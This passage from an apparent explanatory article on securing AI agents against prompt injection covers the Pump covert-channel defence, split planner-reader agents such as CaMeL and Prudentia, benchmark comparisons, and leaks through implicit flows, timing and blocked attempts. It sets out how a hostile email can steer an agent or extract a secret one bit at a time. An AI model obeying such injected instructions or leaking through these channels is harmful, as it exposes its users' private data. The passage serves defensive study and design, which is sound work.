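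Every such signal ends in either a short wait or a long one, so the number of different signals that fit into a given time grows like the Fibonacci numbers, multiplying by about 1.618 (the golden ratio) for each short wait added to that time. The leak is therefore log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits, per short wait. With a short wait of 10 milliseconds, the leak is 69 bits a second, enough to reveal a random eight-character password (about 53 bits) in under a second.

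Blocking all acknowledgements would stop this, but messages would then get lost. Kang and Moskowitz instead put a trusted device, the Pump, between the two computers.

1. The less secret computer sends a message. The Pump stores it in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself.
2. The Pump passes the message on to the secret computer, which acknowledges it only to the Pump.
3. The Pump keeps a running average of how long the secret computer has recently taken to acknowledge. It delays its own acknowledgements by random amounts so that they match this average over time.

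The secret computer's timing leaks directly only when the buffer is full, because the Pump must then wait for space before it can accept another message. Malware could try to fill the buffer by responding slowly, but this raises the running average, which slows the sender. The random delays have no fixed maximum. If they did, malware could signal by waiting longer than the maximum.

Kang and Moskowitz estimate that a Pump with a buffer of *n* messages reduces the worst-case leak to less than 1/*n* of what it would be without the Pump. If an acknowledgement takes at least 10 milliseconds, the worst case without the Pump is 100 bits a second. A buffer of 100 messages reduces that to less than one bit a second, so the password now takes at least 53 seconds to leak. The estimate depends partly on judgement, because they considered three ways to exploit the Pump and did not fully analyse the one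 in which malware signals only by changing the average.

The Pump's designers say it barely slows normal use, since a sender gains little by sending faster than the other side can accept. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) counts the delays as a penalty on honest users. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the Pump hardly changes the average rate, but someone with a few urgent messages may have to wait even when the buffer has room. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, endorses Moskowitz and Kang's broader conclusion that nobody can completely eliminate covert channels without significant operational costs.

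### When an email has to steer the plan

A split agent has return paths from the reader to the planner, which threaten integrity, and from the agent to outsiders, which threaten confidentiality.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar." The planner can write a short program before anyone reads the email:

```
email = fetch_latest_email()
if ask_reader("Is this a meeting request?", email, format=YesNo):
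    when = ask_reader("When is the meeting?", email, format=DateTime)
    add_to_calendar(when)
```

The email's content determines whether the last two lines run and supplies the date, but it can't add a line. This works for the simplest meeting requests. But a sender might propose Tuesday at three and ask visitors to register first on the company's website, which will email them an entry code to include in the invitation. The plan has no line for registering because the planner had no information about this step, and the planner can't add one unless it receives more information about the email.

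| What the email determines | What the planner has to learn | What a hostile email could do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to add a meeting | Nothing, if it wrote the branch in advance | Cause a false entry or prevent a real one |
| The date and time | Nothing, because the calendar tool receives them | Put a false time in the calendar |
| Which of several expected steps comes next | Nothing, or one choice from a list | Trigger the wrong step on the list |
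| A step nobody expected | A description of the step | Try to make the planner use any of its tools |

The last row is the difficult one because "Register on our website first" and "send us your calendar first" are both instructions from a stranger. A planner that refuses all such instructions will miss the registration, but one that reads them has to judge which are legitimate. The developer could add registration to the list of expected steps, but the next email may ask for something else. Listing every tool as a possible step would let the email's author control the tools, as happened when Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL the banking task with instructions in a file.

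### How many tasks a fixed plan loses

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of 60 tasks with unexpected steps, covering shopping, software projects and everyday errands. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works, while all of theirs do. Each *AgentDyn* task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells customers to log in. Logging in may send a one-time code to the user's inbox, so an agent that planned only to shop must also read an email. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

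The results below are for GPT-4o on 560 combinations of task and attack. DRIFT plans in advance but uses a second check to allow some departures from the plan.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard2, a filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
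| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other models. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program, which can't include a step the planner learns about later. CaMeL's perfect security score is meaningless here because an agent that completes no tasks gives attackers little to hijack.

Zero is a poor estimate of how CaMeL would do in everyday use, though, since Li and colleagues chose every task to require replanning. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask were failing tasks. This removed help that a real user could give. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests other defences on the same tasks, leaves CaMeL out because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each environment. Missing or unsuitable policies may explain some of the failures.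 But Progent and DRIFT, which can both adjust as they work, also failed many tasks, so the difficulty isn't unique to CaMeL.

More precise requests from users wouldn't solve the problem. *AutoDojo* sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open, and classifies 18 as fully specified. Those 18 still contain steps the agent has to discover.

Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, did best overall. It completed 55.0% of the tasks when not under attack and let 9.0% of attacks through. But Li and colleagues used a standard attack template and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. SecAlign also did well on AgentDojo before Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to the model.

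### Asking the user less often

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, some of whom helped develop FIDES, argue that counting lost tasks gives an incomplete comparison of secured and undefended agents. They point out that earlier studies gave the secured agent no help from the user but let the undefended agent act without asking. In practice, many undefended agents ask permission before doing anything consequential. A fair comparison would therefore also count how often each agent has to interrupt the user.

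The agent Prudentia extends FIDES in three ways. It gives the planner the security policy and the labels on its data, so the planner can look for a plan that needs no approval. Before the planner opens a hidden value, it has to explain why it needs the value and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to endorse the value, which relabels it as trusted.

A single endorsement can replace many approvals. If an email lists ten tasks, FIDES may open it and then need the user's approval for each one. Prudentia can ask once whether the user trusts the email, then carry out all ten.

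Kolluri and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks five times, without attacks. The figures below are averages for GPT-5 and count approvals only on tasks the agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before consequential actions | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same agent, asking only when a label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
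| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The ordinary agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. Separation can therefore reduce interruptions without reducing the number of tasks completed, but only if the planner is capable enough. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without approval. Prudentia also costs more to run. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that an average banking task with GPT-4o cost 3.9 cents, compared with 1.5 for FIDES and 0.4 for the ordinary agent with label checks, though they had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

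In a second test, agents had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated websites. Prudentia needed no approvals and no attacks succeeded, because nothing in other users' posts affected what it had to do. This result supports separation for tasks that don't depend on untrusted content, but it is little evidence about the registration step in the meeting example. Li and colleagues also count few tasks of that kind in AgentDojo.

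The security claim for tasks that do need approval assumes that users stop any harmful action they see. In Anthropic's test, only 13.6% of people did. Wrongly endorsing an email can do more harm than wrongly approving a single action, because it lets a hidden instruction reach the planner with a trusted label. The one approval that replaced ten may then permit actions that the user would have refused individually. Prudentia's figures show that agents can ask for approval much less often, so developers could make each request slower and more detailed.

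### What an observer learns from the steps

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. In the meeting request example, the planner might give the reader both the stranger's email and the user's diary, so that the agent accepts only if the user is free. The stranger could hide an instruction in the email to answer "yes" only if the diary mentions a meeting with a particular company. If the reader follows the instruction, the agent sends either a standard acceptance or nothing, and the stranger learns whether the user is meeting that company without receiving any text from the diary.

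Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, because a decision reveals the secret without copying it. A side channel is any unintended clue of this kind, including how long a step takes or whether it fails. Labels on data can miss such leaks, because the standard acceptance itself contains nothing secret.

Narisetty and colleagues compare seven defences and find that implicit flows and the protection of secrets are the weak points. They also report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels against their own system. Garby and colleagues report that, to keep FIDES usable, its developers chose not to track secrets through decisions that depend on data.

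Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in CaMeL that show why tracking decisions is hard. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips that branch, CaMeL doesn't mark the variable, even though its unchanged value reveals that the branch was skipped. Researchers have known about this problem in ordinary software since the 1970s.

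The other leak comes from failures. Whether CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, so anyone who can see that an attempt failed learns one bit. Many security guarantees allow a one-bit leak, including the one Garby and colleagues proved for their own language. But CaMeL tracks labels inside an ordinary retry loop that the labels don't cover, so an attacker may be able to collect one bit per attempt. Twenty bits are enough to identify a bank balance of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar, because they can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, values. Researchers constructed both examples to test the design, and neither is a recorded attack.

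### What an injection adds to an honest request

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses a standard called relative security, which accepts disclosures that an honest request could also produce. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys injected instructions. An injection counts as a leak only if it lets the attacker tell apart two secrets that the attacker could not tell apart by sending any message to the reference agent.

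Write *R*(*m*, *s*) for what the attacker sees when the real agent receives message *m* and holds secret *s*, and *H*(*m*, *s*) for the same with the reference agent. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂:

> if *R*(*m*, *s*₁) ≠ *R*(*m*, *s*₂) for some message *m*, then *H*(*m*′, *s*₁) ≠ *H*(*m*′, *s*₂) for some message *m*′.

Suppose two diaries are busy at the same times but list different companies for Tuesday at three. An honest meeting request gets the same answer from both, because the user is busy either way. The injected question about the company gets different answers, so the agent fails the test. The agent would pass if the diaries had different free times, because an honest request for a time that is free in only one of them would also get different answers.

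The definition can allow an injection to leak far more than the agent was designed to reveal. Suppose an agent is designed to tell a stranger whether a guess at a four-digit number is right, and an injection makes it send the number itself. An honest guess usually eliminates only one of the 10,000 possibilities. The basic definition still allows the leak, because for any two numbers some honest guess would tell them apart. A stricter version rules it out by fixing the honest message before considering the secret.

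The framework has machine-checked verdicts on 25 small model agents. Several of them concern the kinds of feedback that agents give and receive.

| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text so that the model will not obey it | Leaks, unless the model respects the marking |
| User approves one use of the sending tool | Leaks, because an injected message can use the approval first |
| User approves the exact message | Secure if the attacker sees only messages; leaks if the attacker also sees timing |
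| One message allowed per run | Secure if the plan sends it before reading untrusted content; can leak otherwise |
| Split agent without labels | Leaks, because the reader can quote private notes in its answer |
| Split agent with labels on data | Secure, but blocks the honest reply too; leaks if the attacker sees refused requests |
| The same, with a plan that branches on the reader's answer | Leaks |

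The verdict on exact approval creates a problem similar to the one that led to the Pump. An injected attempt to send private data gets through only if the data is identical to the approved reply. The attacker receives the same reply either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two match, so the timing reveals the match.

These verdicts are more reliable as warnings than as guarantees. A proved leak gives developers a specific case to test, while some of the "secure" verdicts cover only one attack. An agent can also leak when developers combine tools that are each secure alone. One model agent is secure with only an inbox or only a web-page fetcher, but leaks with both.

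The proofs exclude agents that choose each step as they go, since such agents have no fixed plan to compare with. They also exclude tools whose answers depend on what the agent asks, such as a search engine run by the attacker. AgentDyn's tasks require this kind of flexibility, so the agents with the best guarantees are currently the least able to do them.

### Will attackers use these channels?

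The history of air gaps suggests that developers should worry about simple attacks before covert signals. Researchers have studied covert physical signals for years, but ESET found no documented attack that used them, and the known spying tools carried data out on USB drives. Someone attacking an AI agent also has simpler options, such as putting a false account number in an invoice or relying on a tired user to approve a request.

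That history may be a poor guide to software boundaries. To send a covert signal across an air gap, an attacker needs malware on the isolated computer and a receiver that can pick up the signal. An agent that reads and answers email provides rough equivalents of both, because the hostile email goes straight to the agent and the reply goes to the attacker's inbox. Physical signals are often noisy, but it is clear whether an email has arrived. The attacker can also send more emails, which turns a leak of one bit into a leak of many.

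Better defences could also make these channels more attractive. Spies had little need for covert signals while staff kept carrying drives across the gap. If labels reliably stop an agent from sending secret values, a determined attacker will have more reason to look at the agent's decisions.

The risk is greatest for an agent that holds secrets and answers strangers automatically. Its developer could borrow from the Pump by sending every stranger the same acknowledgement at a fixed time, hiding failures, and limiting how many decisions each sender can observe. If each sender could observe one yes-or-no decision a day, an attacker would need twenty days to learn the twenty-bit bank balance from one email address, but only one day with twenty addresses. Honest senders would have to wait up to a day to find out whether the meeting is on.
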